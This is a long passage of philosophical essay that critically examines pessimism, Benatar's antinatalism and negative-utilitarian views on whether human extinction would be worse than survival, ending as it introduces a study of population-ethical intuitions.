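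The Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe gave pessimism a biological basis in his essay "The Last Messiah" (1933). He thought that human consciousness had evolved too far, like antlers that grow too heavy for a deer to carry. People can foresee their own deaths and grasp the suffering of others, and they demand a meaning that nature does not provide. They cope by limiting their thoughts, through methods such as suppressing disturbing ideas, relying on fixed beliefs, and distracting themselves. The essay ends with a call to stop having children. Lynes (2026) uses a passage from it as an epigraph in *Is it Ecologically Just to Be*, then quotes a similar view from the television series *True Detective*, in which detective Rust Cohle calls human consciousness "a tragic misstep in evolution". Zapffe's argument does not assume a cosmic will. If consciousness is an accident of evolution, human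 suffering would end with the last human.

### Leslie's lever

The philosopher John Leslie worried about the consequences of such views. Knutsson (2016) quotes his remark that "scores of" professional philosophers recognise no moral call to keep humanity in existence. In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie claimed that Schopenhauer's pessimism would encourage a person in power to pull a lever that ended humanity. A pessimist who thinks an empty world is better than ours seems to have every reason to bring one about if they can, especially if they can do it without causing pain.

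Ignacio Moya rejects Leslie's claim in *Pessimism and Human Extinction*, a post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). He argues that Schopenhauer and Hartmann would accept extinction only if people chose it freely and fully understood existence. Schopenhauer regards compassion as the best attitude to others, because everyone shares the same essence, and killing people who want to live is not compassionate. He also avoids the language of duty, so his philosophy cannot oblige anyone to pull the lever. In *Human extinction*, Moya (2021) asks whether we should welcome extinction and answers "yes, but not yet". Pessimists can therefore support defences against asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics, though for different reasons from people who think that life is good. In *Human Extinction in the Pessimist Tradition*, Moya says that non-existence is the ultimate goal, but that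 those who already exist have an interest in reducing suffering.

This is a good defence of Schopenhauer, who also had a simpler reason to oppose ending humanity by force. He thought that physical force cannot end the will, so killing everyone would be as futile as killing oneself.

It fits Hartmann less well. He does believe in duties, and he wants people to adopt the goals of the Unconscious as their own. Moya writes that Hartmann leaves no room for ending people's lives against their will. But although Hartmann hoped for very wide agreement, he says that only part of humanity needs to be convinced, provided that this part contains more than half of the active spirit in the universe. Suppose humanity came to contain 90 per cent of that spirit, shared equally among eight billion people. About 56 per cent of them could then end the universe, and the other 3.5 billion would vanish whether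 they agreed or not, along with every animal.

Even where Moya's reply succeeds, it shows only that imposing extinction would be wrong, not that the resulting world would be bad. If vacuum decay destroyed the Earth tonight without warning or pain, nobody would have imposed extinction, so a pessimist who objects to the lever only because of the lack of consent would have no objection. If the future has negative expected value, this event would not be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition. Schopenhauer could still say that the victims had lost their chance of renunciation, and Hartmann that the universe had lost one of its chances of redemption. Both answers make involuntary extinction worse than voluntary extinction, but only if their theories of the will are correct.

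Pessimists have ample reason to prevent the asteroid impacts, wars and pandemics that people actually fear, because these would cause immense suffering and many would leave survivors in worse conditions than before. A quick and complete extinction is a harder case for them. Compassion gives them a reason to deflect the asteroid for the sake of people who dread death, but also a reason to let it hit, to spare everyone who would otherwise be born later. If each life is worth −1 and each generation has eight billion people, waiting ten generations for humanity to choose its own end adds up to −80 billion. Moya accepts that the conditions for a voluntary end may never arise, in which case the total would keep falling for as long as humanity survived.

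A pessimist can accept that cost by treating consent as a strict limit on what anyone may do to others, however much suffering violating it would prevent. But a rule against killing people is not a reason to rescue them from an asteroid. If Schopenhauer's ethics contains no duties, it contains no duty to deflect the asteroid. Moya is therefore right that pessimists can support asteroid defences, but he has not shown that their pessimism gives them a reason to do so when extinction would be painless.

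### Objections and the pessimists' answers

Hartmann himself made the most direct objection to Schopenhauer, which is that some pleasures do not relieve a lack. Someone who hears an unfamiliar song through an open window may enjoy it without having wanted any music. Schopenhauer accepted that no want precedes the pure happiness of enjoying art and knowledge, but he replied that this happiness is brief, that few people are capable of it, and that this capability comes with a greater capacity for suffering. With this reply, he gives up the claim that all happiness is negative. If some pleasures are positive, their number and worth are matters of fact, and one can no longer infer from the nature of desire that every life is bad.

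Also, not every desire is probably painful. A hungry person who can smell dinner cooking may enjoy the appetite as well as the meal. Schopenhauer could reply that even a mild desire involves some discontent, since otherwise the person would not bother to eat. But a person can prefer one state to another without suffering in either. If "suffering" covers every unsatisfied preference, then life is full of suffering, but that is no longer obviously terrible.

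Most people also say that they are glad to be alive. Hartmann replies that these reports are unreliable because people forget unpleasant experiences more easily than pleasant ones, expect the future to be better than the past, and like to appear happier than they are. Above all, he argues, they have an instinct to go on living, which would make them value life whether or not it was good. These are reasonable grounds for distrusting what people say about their lives as a whole. But they do not show that lives are bad on balance, because people may overrate lives that are in fact good.

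Hartmann tries to avoid the bias with a thought experiment. Death visits a healthy, educated and fortunate man in his prime, and offers him a choice between annihilation and living exactly the same life again, with no memory of having lived it before. Hartmann doubts that the man would, after calm reflection, choose to repeat his life. If he did, Hartmann would suspect him of thoughtlessness or of following his instinct. The test is therefore unfair, since Hartmann counts a refusal as evidence for pessimism but gives little weight to an acceptance. Hartmann also concedes that a pleasure based on an illusion is as real as any other while it lasts, and that one must judge each creature's life by its own feelings. He replies that growing intelligence will destroy the illusions, so his pessimistic conclusion about people made happy by illusions rests on a doubtful prediction about progress.

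Another objection is that it may be possible to end suffering without ending the beings who suffer. The article in The Conversation accuses Hartmann of confusing the two, and cites the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that genetic engineering could replace pain with "gradients of bliss". People would then act to move from one degree of pleasure to a higher one. Schopenhauer would answer that people who lacked nothing would soon be bored, and Hartmann would answer that their nerves would tire of pleasure. Both answers assume that feelings will always work as they do now, but Pearce proposes to change how they work. If he is right that this is possible, the hope for humanity's future is not an illusion, although it could still be disappointed.

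Finally, few philosophers now believe in a cosmic will. The fact that we feel ourselves striving does not show that gravity is also a kind of striving. A pessimist can answer that the case against life does not need this claim, since anyone can observe desire, boredom and pain. Schopenhauer himself invited optimists to walk through hospitals, prisons and battlefields, and Zapffe argued for a similar conclusion from biology. This answer is sound as far as the value of life is concerned. But Schopenhauer relied on the cosmic will to explain why suicide is futile, and Hartmann relied on the Unconscious to explain why misery would return if humanity simply died out. Without the metaphysics, pessimism is easier to believe, but the lever would then work, and pessimists could object only that nobody has the right to pull it.

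## Benatar: the argument that coming into existence is always a harm

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar reaches a conclusion close to Schopenhauer's without relying on the idea of a cosmic will. He starts from judgements he thinks most people already make about having children, and he accepts that some pleasures are good in themselves, not just relief from pain. He still concludes that coming into existence is always a harm and that humanity should die out sooner rather than later. If he is right, even the prospect of billions of very happy people gives no reason to regret extinction.

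### The asymmetry

Benatar compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists. He uses pain and pleasure to stand for harms and benefits in general.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, unless it is a deprivation for somebody |

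The controversial claims are in the right-hand column, where Benatar treats the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure differently. Someone who never exists cannot be deprived of pleasure, so Benatar thinks its absence is no worse than its presence would have been.

He then compares the columns row by row. Never existing is better in the row for pain. Existing has no advantage in the row for pleasure, because the pleasure is good for the person who has it but its absence would not have been worse. Never existing therefore has one advantage and no disadvantages. Benatar objects that subtracting the pain from the pleasure in the left-hand column, as most people would, does not compare existing with never existing.

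The asymmetry implies that a life of bliss marred by a single pinprick is worse than no life. Benatar accepts this, though he says that the harm would be tiny and that benefits to other people, such as the parents, could easily outweigh it. The asymmetry therefore does not imply that coming into existence is a serious harm. Benatar regards a life with no pain as neither a harm nor a benefit.

Some critics accept the table but want to put numbers in it. Suppose a life contains 10 units of pain and 50 of pleasure. Existing scores 40, while never existing scores 10 for the absent pain and 0 for the absent pleasure. By this method, existing is better whenever there is more than twice as much pleasure as pain.

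Benatar replies with an analogy about two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy never falls ill but lacks the capacity to recover quickly. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy, who doesn't need it. The numerical method would imply that it is better to be Sick if his quick recoveries save him more than twice as much suffering as he endures, which is absurd.

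The philosopher Skott Brill objected that quick recovery is only a means to something else, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar answered in his 2012 replies to critics that the analogy needs only a good that someone can lack without being deprived. But Healthy can do without quick recovery because he already has the health it would give him. A person who never exists does not already have what pleasure would give. The analogy fits pleasures that only relieve a discomfort, but not the enjoyment of art that Hartmann cited against Schopenhauer.

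### Four common judgements

Benatar does not try to prove the asymmetry from anything more basic. He argues that it best explains four judgements that most people share:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
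- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, that they did not.
- We are sad for people who suffer in distant countries, but we do not mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty island or on Mars.

Benatar warns that rejecting the asymmetry has implications that are hard to accept. If absent pleasures are bad, we have a reason to create happy people for their own sake, and we should feel sorry for Martians who never existed. If absent pains are not good, we have no reason based on a child's interests to avoid creating a child who would be miserable.

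People who hold the total view willingly accept some of these implications. They think that an empty planet is a missed opportunity, even if there is nobody to pity. Benatar replies that they treat people as containers for happiness, when happiness matters only because it is good for people.

The judgement about Mars is also weaker evidence than it seems, because we do not celebrate the absence of suffering there either. Benatar anticipates this objection and says that the test is whether we would call the absence of suffering good if asked, not whether we feel joy about it. But if asked, plenty of people would presumably also call it good for a barren planet to have a billion happy inhabitants.

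### Whether absent pain is good for anyone

An obvious objection is that absent pain cannot be good if it is good for nobody. Benatar means that it is good for the person who would have existed, not good from an impersonal point of view. In a footnote quoted by the blog For the Love of Wisdom, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman reports him as saying that the asymmetry is entirely about what is good or bad for that person. In 2012 he added that absent pain is neutral in itself and "good" only in being better than the pain would have been, judged by that person's interests.

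This makes the claim coherent. It is harder to explain why the interests of a merely possible person can make the absence of pain better but cannot make the absence of pleasure worse.

Benatar answers that pleasure is good for the people who have it, but that it is not good for there to be more people having it. He imagines beings called shmersons, who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, and finds it bizarre to think the world is worse without them. That may be bizarre, but if pleasure is good only when somebody exists to feel it, we would expect pain to be bad only when somebody exists to feel it, and then the absence of shmersons in agony would not be good either. Benatar can reply only that we judge the two cases differently. His case for the asymmetry therefore depends on the four judgements, and on whether some other principle explains them as well.

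### Rival explanations

Rivka Weinberg thinks that Benatar's conclusion is probably right but that his argument fails. She suggests that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. Creating a miserable person sets back somebody's interests, but failing to create a happy person does not. Benatar objects that she considers only what happens when someone breaks each supposed duty. He argues that the result is reversed when someone fulfils it, because creating the happy person benefits someone who exists, whereas not creating the miserable person benefits nobody who exists.

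David Boonin treats the value of pain and pleasure symmetrically, but adds the principle that, other things equal, it is wrong to make a choice if there will then be an actual person for whom it made things worse. The principle forbids creating miserable people but does not require creating happy ones. It also permits a couple to have Boonin's "Lucky Child", who will experience a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain.

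Benatar asks why we should accept this principle rather than its mirror image, which would make it wrong to pass up a choice that would make things better for an actual person. He also notes that Boonin's principle concerns duties, so it cannot explain the judgements about regret or Mars. If the absence of a happy child is worse for that possible child, as Boonin's account of value allows, then there is something to regret.

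The second criticism is the better one. Benatar calls his own asymmetry "a fundamental moral truth" and says that every argument has to end somewhere, so he has little ground to object if Boonin's ends at a principle too. The choice between them depends on which beliefs one would rather keep. Boonin can explain the duty not to create misery without implying that a pinprick makes a blissful life worse than none. He has to give up the view that nobody could regret the happy child's absence for the child's sake, but many people would probably find that easier than accepting the claim about the pinprick.

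Benatar replies that intuitions in favour of procreation are untrustworthy, because evolution favours creatures that have them. A species whose lives were far worse than ours might find it equally obvious that its members' births did them no harm. This is a fair reason to be cautious about our intuition about the pinprick case, but evolution may also have shaped the intuitions behind the four judgements.

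Another difficulty is the step from single lives to whole worlds. Benatar says that we should be indifferent between a painless, happy life and no life. The philosopher Campbell Brown replies that this, together with the rest of Benatar's view, leads to a dubious verdict about which outcomes are better. One possible source of the problem is that an ecstatic painless life is better than a mildly pleasant one, but if each were exactly as good as no life, the two would have to be equally good. Benatar can say that his values apply only within a single comparison and are not points on a scale. But to show that a world without people is better than a world with them, he needs some way to rank worlds.

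### The quality of life

Benatar's other main argument is that even the best lives are very bad. He offers it to people who reject the asymmetry as well as to those who accept it. Like Hartmann, he distrusts what people say about their own lives, but he cites psychological research on three tendencies:

- The Pollyanna principle is a tendency towards optimism. In several studies, people asked to recall events from their lives listed many more good ones than bad. Most people also think they are better off than average.
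- Through adaptation, people whose circumstances get worse are unhappy at first, then lower their expectations and report nearly as much satisfaction as before.
- People judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares.

Benatar then lists what he thinks people overlook. If the quality of a life depends on how it feels, one should count the hours that even healthy people spend hungry, tired, too hot, too cold or needing the toilet. If it depends on satisfying desires, most desires go unsatisfied for a time, many are never satisfied, and new ones replace those that are. If it depends on a list of objective goods, people have drawn up the list to suit human limits. Perhaps we consider death at forty tragic and death at ninety normal only because nobody lives to 240.

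He also denies that one can measure how good a life is by subtracting the bad from the good. Some suffering may be too terrible for any amount of good to outweigh, so a life with 15 units of good and 5 of bad may be better than one with 70 of good and 50 of bad, although the second has the larger surplus.

Brooke Alan Trisel questions the evidence for a general optimism bias because so many psychological studies use American undergraduates, and he cites research in which Japanese subjects were less optimistic. Benatar replies that other studies found the bias in children and mill-workers, and that the research on Japanese subjects examined only expectations about the future. Saul Smilansky argues that people's reports of happiness deserve considerable weight, partly because they are higher in countries where one would expect life to be better. Benatar answers that people everywhere might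 overestimate the quality of their lives by a similar amount. If everyone added three points to the true score, people with true scores of 5 and 2 would report 8 and 5, still three points apart.

This is a good answer to Smilansky, but the bias alone does not show that most lives are bad. In the example, both true scores are still above zero. Benatar would have to show that the exaggeration is larger than the happiness people report, and the studies he cites do not measure that. Adaptation may reduce suffering as well as hide it. If the quality of life depends on how it feels, an hour of hunger that somebody barely notices is barely bad. Benatar concedes that thinking one's life is good can make it somewhat better, though not as good as one thinks.

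Trisel also objected that Benatar judges life by a standard of perfection that nobody could meet. Benatar compares this to marking a student's work out of 100, which does not commit the examiner to failing everyone who scores less. He then suggests that perhaps only a perfect life is worth starting, though a life far below perfection could still be worth continuing. But that sets the pass mark for starting a life at 100, and the only reason he has given for this is the asymmetry. Without the asymmetry, the gap between our lives and perfect ones shows that our lives could be better, but not that they are bad.

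Benatar also has a more modest argument that does not require most lives to be bad. Every child risks severe pain, assault, disease and early death, and parents impose these risks on someone who cannot consent. Benatar calls this "Russian roulette" played with the child's life. He cites a World Health Organization estimate that tens of millions of people a year have moderate to severe pain without adequate treatment, including 5.5 million with terminal cancer. The argument is a serious challenge to casual procreation, but it does not show that the future as a whole would be worse than nothing, because it may be wrong to gamble with another person's life even if most such gambles turn out well.

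### Whether death would be better

Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that the asymmetry implies pro-mortalism, the view that suicide is always or almost always preferable to living on. They reasoned that when somebody dies, the absence of further pain is good, and the absence of further pleasure does not seem bad, since nobody is left to miss it.

Benatar replies that the dead differ from people who never existed, because death deprives an existing person of the pleasures they would have had. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus deny that death deprives anyone of anything. Benatar says that if they are right, killing people does not harm them, whether or not antinatalism is true, and pro-mortalism is no longer alarming.

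Christopher Belshaw argues that if the pain ahead is a reason not to start a life, it is also a reason to end one. Benatar replies that people who already exist have an interest in continuing to exist, which can outweigh the pain. The asymmetry therefore does not imply that a little pain is enough reason to end a life when the interest in living is strong.

Benatar is less effective in defending the quality-of-life argument against Leak's objection that, if lives are as bad as Benatar says, most are not worth continuing. He replies that the worst part of a life may lie many years in the future or already be over, so it may be reasonable to go on living now. He also admits that he thinks suicide is rational more often than most people believe.

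Smilansky argues that the rarity of suicide counts against Benatar's view, because more people would end their lives if those lives were so bad. Benatar replies that evolution gave people a strong urge to live, and that many who want to die stay alive to spare their families. Both are good reasons not to infer from the suicide rate that life is good or that it is bad.

### Population and extinction

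Benatar thinks that the ideal number of new people is zero, and that even one person in all of history would have been too many. The abstract on the University of Cape Town's *Better Never to Have Been* page says that it would be better if humanity became extinct "as a result of there being no new people". He distinguishes dying-extinction, in which people live out their lives and nobody replaces them, from killing-extinction, in which something kills people until none are left. He thinks killing-extinction is worse because it cuts lives short, and because people who set out to kill their own species would wrong their victims.

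In his 2008 Crooked Timber review of Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been*, Harry Brighouse explains that Benatar's view permits people to refrain from having children and to choose abortion, but not to murder or to force anyone to have an abortion. Benatar also thinks there should be a legal right to have children, at least for now.

These limits separate his view of outcomes from his view of what people may do. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses "antinatalism" for the claim that extinction is the better outcome even if the additional people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. She says that if the ranking of outcomes determines which actions are right, choosing survival is wrong on this view. By the same reasoning, pulling Leslie's lever might be right. Benatar can refuse to pull it without relying on Schopenhauer's metaphysics, because killing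 people harms and wrongs them. But by his own reckoning, eight billion deaths may do less harm than all the births they would prevent.

Benatar admits that even a voluntary end would be hard on the last generation. Nobody younger would be there to grow food, run hospitals or bury the dead, and people's hopes for the future beyond their own lives would not be fulfilled. But some generation has to be the last, he argues, and delay passes these burdens to other people and adds the harm of every life in between. He calculates that if a couple have three children, and each descendant also has three, the couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. For Benatar, the number of births matters, not the date of extinction. An asteroid that struck in 24 years would be no worse in this respect than one that struck in 12, if people had children at half the rate.

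Benatar also considers a phased extinction, in which a few smaller generations look after the ones before them. Suppose that every new life is a harm of 10 units and that belonging to the last generation adds 5 more. If eight billion people have no children, the additional harm is 40 billion units. If they have two billion children, who then have none, and this completely spares the older generation the harm of being last, the additional harm is 30 billion, so phasing is better. If every new life is a harm of 20 units, the additional harm from phasing rises to 50 billion, and stopping at once is better. Benatar does not claim to know which case is closer to reality, and adds that a right not to be created might rule out phasing even where it reduces the total harm.

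Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that Benatar treats the last people as if they were all alike and ignores who among them would suffer most. In a real decline, the poorest would presumably run out of food and care first. This is a fair complaint about how he would end humanity, and it casts some doubt on his claim that delay gains nothing, because a richer and more equal society might look after its last members better. But if each new life is as great a harm as he thinks, that gain would hardly justify many more generations.

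Whether and how these routes count as existential catastrophes depends on the definition. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, dying-extinction and killing-extinction are both catastrophes if they come before technological maturity, even if Benatar is right. Phased extinction is also a catastrophe, unless humanity reaches maturity while shrinking, in which case its end might count as subsequent ruination. Under the 2002 definition, a sudden killing-extinction is a bang, but dying-extinction would take about a century and may be too slow to count as a bang. If Benatar is right, Bostrom's exception applies to dying-extinction anyway, and perhaps to killing-extinction too. If he is wrong, people who stopped having children because of his arguments would come close to Bostrom's "erroneous collective suicide", although nobody would have killed themselves.

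Under Greaves's definition, ending humanity by not having children would not be an existential catastrophe if every future life would be a harm. Killing everyone would be an atrocity, but it would not be an existential catastrophe either if the future it prevented would have been worse than the killing.

### The harm humans do

Benatar calls these arguments philanthropic because they are about sparing people the harm of existing. He thinks a strong misanthropic argument also supports the same conclusion. *Homo sapiens* is a destructive species, so anyone who creates more humans can expect to add to the harm humans do, especially to animals. The victims here are those who suffer because of the new people, rather than the new people themselves, as in the case made by the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. The argument therefore becomes weaker if humans learn to behave better.

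In the New York Times essay *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May (2018) tentatively suggests that our extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He says that humans cause animals enormous suffering through climate change, expansion into their habitats, and above all factory farming, which breeds millions of animals for lives of misery. He compares humanity to Oedipus or King Lear, who do wrong but keep our sympathy.

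Unlike Benatar, May thinks that a world without people would have lost something valuable, including art, science and the capacity to wonder at the universe. But he says it would be wrong to sacrifice even one innocent person to save the works of Shakespeare. He argues that the suffering we cause animals must greatly outweigh our cultural achievements, unless animals matter far less than humans. He does not conclude that living people should kill themselves, since they have much to lose. In a later passage quoted by the blog Delight Springs (2026), he calls the essay "very preliminary" but still thinks the question deserves serious consideration.

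May weighs animal suffering against art and science but not against the ordinary happiness of billions of people, which would also end with humanity. He sees no reason to expect our treatment of animals to improve "any time soon", but extinction would prevent even a distant future in which people might have given up factory farming.

May's argument also fits awkwardly with Benatar's asymmetry, which applies to every creature that can feel. May counts the loss of a habitat among humanity's wrongs. On Benatar's view, the loss is terrible for the animals that starve, but it also prevents the births of later animals, each of which would have been harmed by existing. If humans disappeared and wild animals filled the space they left, the philanthropic argument applied to animals would give Benatar a reason to regret part of the result, and he would prefer a planet with no conscious life.

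## Giving suffering more weight than happiness

Benatar's asymmetry gives no weight to the happiness of people who might never exist. But someone can believe that most lives are good and that happy people make the world better, and still reject the survival assumption because they think suffering counts for more than happiness. A future with nine billion lives at +10 and one billion at −10 is worth 80 billion on the total view. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, this future is still better than an empty world, but if suffering counts more than nine times as much, it is worse.

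### Three ways of giving priority to suffering

Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the goal of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by Toby Ord, explains that Popper proposed this as a principle of public policy, alongside two others about tolerance and tyranny. Later philosophers turned it into a complete moral theory, under which an act is right if and only if no alternative would result in less suffering. On this theory, the future described above is worth −10 billion, and even a blissful future with one toothache in it is worse than no future.

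Other views count happiness too, but give suffering a higher, finite weight. On these views, whether survival is better than extinction depends on that weight and on how much happiness and suffering the future contains.

On a third kind of view, no amount of happiness can outweigh the most severe suffering, although happiness can outweigh milder pains. Philosophers call this priority "lexical" because it ranks outcomes by the most severe suffering before anything else, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before the rest. Knutsson and Vinding, who find suffering-focused views compelling, give the example of a person whose entire family has just been murdered, and add that far more gruesome things happen. If happiness cannot outweigh such suffering, a future could be worse than nothing even if only a tiny minority of its people suffered this way.

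### Smart's world-exploder and Knutsson's reply

In his short 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive is otherwise certain to suffer to some extent before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. Strict negative utilitarianism therefore requires the ruler to use it, though almost everyone would call this wicked. The same reasoning supports individual murders, even slightly painful ones, because a lifetime of toothache and illness usually involves more pain than a quick stabbing. Popper could object by appealing to his principle against tyranny. Smart replies that even benevolent tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if everyone were dead.

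Benatar can say that an empty world would be better but that killing people to bring it about would be wrong. Strict negative utilitarians cannot hold both views, because they judge acts only by the suffering that results.

Simon Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness minus suffering, has a parallel problem. Suppose eight billion people have lives worth +50 each, for a total of 400 billion. A ruler could painlessly kill them and replace them with beings whose lives would total 401 billion. If no other option would do better, traditional utilitarianism implies that the ruler should do this, even if the original people lived in a paradise without suffering. It also implies that killing everyone without replacement would be right if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness and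 no other option were better.

Knutsson finds the killing that traditional utilitarianism recommends harder to accept. People already approve of some killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or the police shoot an attacker, but creating more happiness does not seem a good enough reason to kill. These comparisons support his view less than he suggests, because the vet acts for the sake of an animal whose remaining life would be bad, whereas Smart's ruler kills many people who would have enjoyed the rest of their lives.

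Some utilitarians say that such killing would never be the best option in real life, and Knutsson argues that both theories can use this defence. If humans died out, more wild animals might take their place and suffer, and another civilisation might evolve and spread suffering through space. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. An artificial intelligence capable of killing everyone might create far more beings that can suffer. Negative utilitarians therefore have practical reasons not to attempt such killing, but these reasons would not apply if the ruler's weapon could permanently end all sentient life.

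Knutsson has a good answer to traditional utilitarians who use Smart's case to support their own theory, but not to people who reject both theories because they think killing everyone is wrong whatever the results. The parallel he draws between the two theories also covers only the killing, as he acknowledges. Replacement leaves a populated world, and if the new beings count as humanity's successors, the massacre need not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Strict negative utilitarians, by contrast, prefer an empty world to a nearly perfect one, even if the world became empty because everyone died naturally.

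In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by basing negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain. Knutsson defends the strict theory more directly, by denying that anybody ever has a positive experience. When he examines what people would call the high points of his own life, he finds mostly relief. He accepts that others describe their experiences differently, and doesn't know how to settle the disagreement. This defence brings him close to Schopenhauer, because if no experience is positive, no life can be better than neutral. People who think happiness is real but less important than suffering need a different defence.

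### Gustafsson's cases

Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, agrees that many familiar objections to the theory have counterparts for traditional utilitarianism, so they do little to show which is better. He looks for cases without a counterpart. In his main case, the same people live equally long in both outcomes, so the choice involves no killing and no new people:

- In the first outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick.
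- In the second, one person endures a century of torture, and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain.

If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, strict negative utilitarianism favours the second outcome once the population exceeds a trillion. Yet everyone, including the torture victim, would presumably much prefer the first, which is also more equal and contains less torture.

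Magnus Vinding responds in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. He points out that the case works only if pinpricks can add up to something worse than torture, which lexical views deny. He also offers a parallel case against traditional utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century followed by a tiny pain. In the other, one person endures a century of torture, while everyone else has equal amounts of tiny pains and tiny pleasures, followed by two extra tiny pleasures. With a large enough population, traditional utilitarianism favours the outcome with the torture.

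This is a serious objection to traditional utilitarianism, but it is not quite a counterpart to Gustafsson's case. If a tiny pain counts as −1 and a tiny pleasure as +1, everyone except the victim gains three units from the second outcome. One person suffers horribly so that others can have slightly more, which is a familiar difficulty for any theory that adds up small benefits. In Gustafsson's case, the outcome that negative utilitarianism favours is worse for everyone, unless a century of bliss is worth nothing to them. Vinding notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists do think a painless neutral life is better than a blissful one with a pinprick. Gustafsson's case will not persuade them, but it should trouble anyone who thinks happiness has some value.

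Gustafsson raises another objection to lexical views, which compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. A lexical view with a sharp threshold favours the century of pain. Vinding gives two possible replies. One is to accept this result and place the threshold where mere discomfort becomes real pain. The other is to hold that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering, but that no sharp line separates them.

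The second reply is more attractive, but it faces a problem. Suppose pains are ranked from torture to mild discomfort in tiny steps. If one person suffering any pain in the series were always less bad than enough people suffering the next milder one, then one person being tortured would be less bad than enough people feeling mild discomfort. Anyone who holds a lexical view must therefore accept that at some step no number of people suffering the milder pain would be worse, or that at some steps it is unclear whether any number would be.

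### Mogensen's argument

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that a lexical view, though it might seem extreme, follows from five assumptions that many people would find individually plausible. He concludes that some lives are so full of suffering that adding even one of them makes an outcome worse, however many excellent lives are added with it. He does not endorse this conclusion, but asks what one must accept to avoid it.

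| Assumption | What it says | Cost of denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other | Some populations are not comparable, which creates puzzles about choice, and a weaker version of the conclusion still follows |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Rankings can go round in circles |
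| Separability | People whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which option is better | Whether it is good to have a child may depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how well they lived |
| Priority of torture | Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living | Ten billion lives of agony may be better than a vast number of lives that are almost worth living |
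| Good lives can always be outweighed | Adding good lives makes things worse if enough bad lives come with them, even if these are only slightly bad | Some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones |

The proof assumes that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of "lousy" lives, meaning lives with welfare just below zero. If one tortured life were no worse than some number of lousy lives, say a million, then by separability and transitivity, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion lousy ones. This contradicts the assumption, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

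By the last assumption, adding a trillion blissful lives to the world would be bad if enough lousy lives were added with them. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives together, so adding the trillion blissful lives with one tortured life would be bad too.

Mogensen thinks completeness is the easiest of the first three assumptions to give up, but that giving it up achieves little. It would still follow that some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of good ones. He cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives would stay below ten billion only if each person's chance of having one were less than one in a billion billion.

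A total utilitarian will deny the priority of torture. If a tortured life is worth −1,000 and a lousy life −1, ten billion tortured lives total −10 trillion, so eleven trillion lousy lives are worse. Many people find this hard to believe, although total utilitarians were committed to it before Mogensen wrote. One could instead say that the tortured population is neither better nor worse than the lousy one. But then the other assumptions, without completeness, would imply that wiping out all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives in it, however good the other lives were.

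One can deny the last assumption by measuring each life with two numbers, one for things that matter deeply, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for minor pleasures and pains. A gain in the first outranks any loss in the second. This ranking also affects whether we should judge the world to be good today. A trout may produce 20,000 young in her lifetime, nearly all of which soon die, and there are about ten thousand trillion ants. If such lives are slightly worse than nothing, together they could outweigh all human happiness, unless no number of them can outweigh the best human lives. Denying the assumption removes the proof that good lives cannot outweigh torture, but one still needs a reason to think that they can.

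Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of his conclusion is that it seems to support extinction. The philosopher Roger Crisp raises the same issue in the New Statesman (2021) by asking whether someone who could deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth should do it. Crisp questions the obvious answer, that they should, because survival would bring a huge amount of suffering to humans and to the far more numerous animals.

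Mogensen's conclusion does not by itself imply that extinction would be better than survival. One could set the threshold for a terrible life so low that nobody may ever live one, though history gives little reason to expect this. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding adds that the conclusion compares terrible lives only with good ones. It does not address how bad it is to kill people, and a violent extinction might be worse than the suffering it prevents. If people survive, they might also abolish suffering throughout nature. But Vinding doubts that extinction would be bad if everyone chose not to have children, and in that case his point about killing gives no reason to prefer survival.

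### How people trade happiness against suffering

These arguments depend on intuitions, and philosophers' intuitions may be unusual. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested other people's intuitions in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total.

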